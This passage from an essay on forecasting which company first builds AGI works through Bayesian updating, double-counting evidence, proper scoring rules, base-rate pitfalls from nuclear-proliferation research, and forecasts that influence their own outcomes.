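The forecaster estimates how likely that resignation would be in each case. If B is going to win, its lead team has less reason to leave, so the chance is only 0.04. If N is going to win, it needs founders, who could come from that team, so the chance is 0.20. If A or C is going to win, the chance is 0.10. The forecaster then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance and dividing each of the four products by their sum, 0.097, to get the new probabilities.

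| Candidate | Starting probability | Chance of the resignation if this candidate will win | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| N | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.31 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.99 because of rounding. The probabilities for A and C hardly change, because the resignation is about as likely if either of them wins as it is on average. Most of the probability that B loses goes to N.

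The 0.31 is split between the new company and all the companies still unfounded. If the new company is going to win, the team was certain to resign. If a company still unfounded is going to win, the resignation is perhaps as likely as it is under A or C, at 0.10. The weighted average of these is 0.20 only if the new company had a ninth of N's starting probability. Applying the rule again gives the new company about 0.17 and the companies still unfounded about 0.14 together.

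The result also depends on guesses. Ordinary turnover, such as the yearly departures in the transition table, gives some idea of how often researchers leave whoever is winning, but no table gives the chance that a lead team leaves if N will win. If that chance is 0.12 rather than 0.20, N's probability rises only to 0.21. A forecaster should try several values before publishing.

News of the resignation will probably arrive more than once. For example, a newspaper reports it, the team registers a company, and a month later B's staff numbers fall. All three reports reflect the same event, but a forecaster who treats the second as new evidence and multiplies by the same chances again will put N at 0.50. Treating the third the same way will raise it to 0.68.

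Related evidence still counts, but the forecaster has to ask how likely it was *given what he already knew*. Suppose the new company raises $2 billion. Investors like famous teams, so the chance of this might be 60% even if A, B or C is going to win, and 80% if N is. N then rises from 0.31 to 0.37, the same as A. If the forecaster instead asked how likely it was that such a company would exist *and* raise $2 billion, he would be counting the resignation twice.

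### The stranger with the same history

A forecaster who has read about Altman or Amodei for years will have opinions of them, and can easily start predicting what they ought to do instead of what they will do. One check is to describe the person's record without the name. For example, an executive promised in 2023 that his company would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The company withdrew the promise in 2026, when it was earning billions. It also held back a finished model for four months that year and delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The forecaster then estimates how likely this executive is to stop for two years while a rival is ahead.

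If the forecaster gives the stranger 5% and Amodei 20%, either the history lacks an important fact or the extra 15 points come from his opinion of Amodei. The forecaster should add any missing fact to the history and count it in the stranger's estimate too. The check works equally well for people he dislikes.

Removing the name also helps forecasters avoid thinking in labels. Tetlock and colleagues note that once people call a person or a government aggressive, the label tends to stick, and that people who think in labels may give nearly the same probability for five years as for 25. A forecaster who merely thinks of a company as "reckless" has no reason to calculate how the probability grows over time. If someone has a constant 3% chance of doing something each year, the chance that they do it at least once is 14% over five years (1 − 0.97^5) and 53% over 25.

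The check will miss an ideal that the forecaster applies to everybody. Kent's analysts expected no foreign leader to blunder, so they would have made the same forecast about a stranger in Khrushchev's position. They needed to ask what in Khrushchev's history would stop him from blundering.

### Publishing and scoring

A common way to score the forecasts in the example is to add up their squared errors. For each candidate, the scorer squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. A perfect total is 0 and the worst possible is 2. If N wins, the starting forecast scores 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.995, and the updated one scores 0.686. If B wins, the update worsens the score from 0.695 to 1.057.

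The update was still sensible. If we weight the four outcomes by their updated probabilities, the updated forecast scores 0.695 on average, better than the starting forecast's 0.752. Counting the resignation twice would score 0.746, almost as bad as ignoring it.

A forecaster can't improve her average by exaggerating, either. If she believes the updated probabilities but declares A certain to win, her expected score is 1.18. This makes the rule "proper", which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines as giving a forecaster the best expected score when she reports the correct probabilities. The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave the winner, so the penalty if N won would be 1.90 under the original probabilities and 1.17 under the updated ones. A forecaster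 who had given N zero would face an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues avoided this by changing every zero to 0.01 before they applied the rule.

One result proves little under any rule, as with the estimate about missiles in Cuba. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the usual answer, which is to score many judgments together. Only one company can be first to build AGI, so a forecaster also needs smaller questions, such as whether Anthropic will extend its delay in January or which company will lead an index in June. Even twenty forecasts at 70% are a rough test, because a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right could easily see from 10 to 18 of them come true.

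Success on small questions may not carry over to large ones. In the nuclear study, Tetlock and colleagues scored each yes-or-no question from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057, while forecasting the base rate every time would have scored about 0.08. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from telling likely countries from unlikely ones, since both groups' probabilities matched actual frequencies quite well. On border changes, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the generalists' 0.092.

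These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to improve on base rates, but there were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and some of the questions were probably easy. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that on the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists would rank a country that went nuclear above one that didn't 97% of the time, and generalists 89% of the time. It attributes such high figures to both easy questions and gifted forecasters. In 1997, North Korea was obviously more likely than Sweden to test a bomb, but the leading AI companies are much harder to tell apart.

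### Biographies that explain too much

Once someone has built something, almost any life story seems to lead up to it. The death of Amodei's father may well help explain why Amodei wants AI to speed up medicine. But a great many people have lost a parent to a disease that soon became curable, and hardly any of them founded an AI company, so such a loss is nearly useless for predicting who will build advanced AI.

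The research on former rebels can mislead in the same way. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that every country that pursued nuclear weapons, apart from Britain and the United States, had a former rebel in power at some point during that pursuit. But most former rebels in power never sought nuclear weapons, which is easy to miss when looking only at the countries that did. The category is also broad. It includes Charles de Gaulle, for fighting the German occupation, and Park Chung-hee, for leading a coup.

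They also cite Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. None of the three had a former rebel as its first leader. But about 64% of the entries in their data are for leaders who had never been rebels, so three such leaders would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (0.64³ is 0.26).

A model that fits past cases well may still predict new ones poorly. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model ranks a leader who pursued the bomb above one who didn't 97% of the time, but they apparently tested it on the same leaders they used to build it. Kaplow and Gartzke observe in *Predicting Proliferation* (2016) that quantitative studies of nuclear weapons have mostly tried to explain past programmes, not predict new ones. A forecaster who thinks some experience leads people to build AGI should write down exactly what counts as that experience before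 testing the idea on new cases.

### Forecasts that builders read

Scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the result. John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring, and it is doubtful for AI. Altman's expectation that Google might build AI first was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI, which made Google less likely to be first. Investors and recruits read forecasts too, and may fund or join the lab that forecasters expect to win.

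Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability that company A will win, and investors react so strongly that the true chance becomes 0.2 plus half the number she publishes. If she publishes 0.4, the true chance is also 0.4, so her forecast is correct once people have read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. But if she were scored by squared error, her expected error would be 0.24, and she could cut it to 0.20 by publishing zero. Investors would desert A, its chance would fall to 0.2, and the outcome would be easier to predict. The scoring rule would reward her for a false forecast that harmed the company.

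The temptation nearly disappears when she has less influence. If the true chance moved by only a tenth as much as her published number, and the honest forecast was still 0.4, she would score best by publishing about 0.39. Most forecasters can therefore ignore the problem, but it may matter for a famous forecaster or a market that investors follow.

Chan designed a simple class of scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the reward for manipulation (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022). Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the forecaster's influence is limited, some rules for such questions can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. The question of who will build AGI first has at least four, even in the invented example.

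An influential forecaster can instead leave a dated copy of her forecast with someone she trusts and publish it after the deadline. This keeps the forecast from influencing the outcome it is scored on, but nobody can use it until then, and regulators may need it. She could show it to regulators privately, or publish only her short-term forecasts, which give investors and founders less reason to change their plans.
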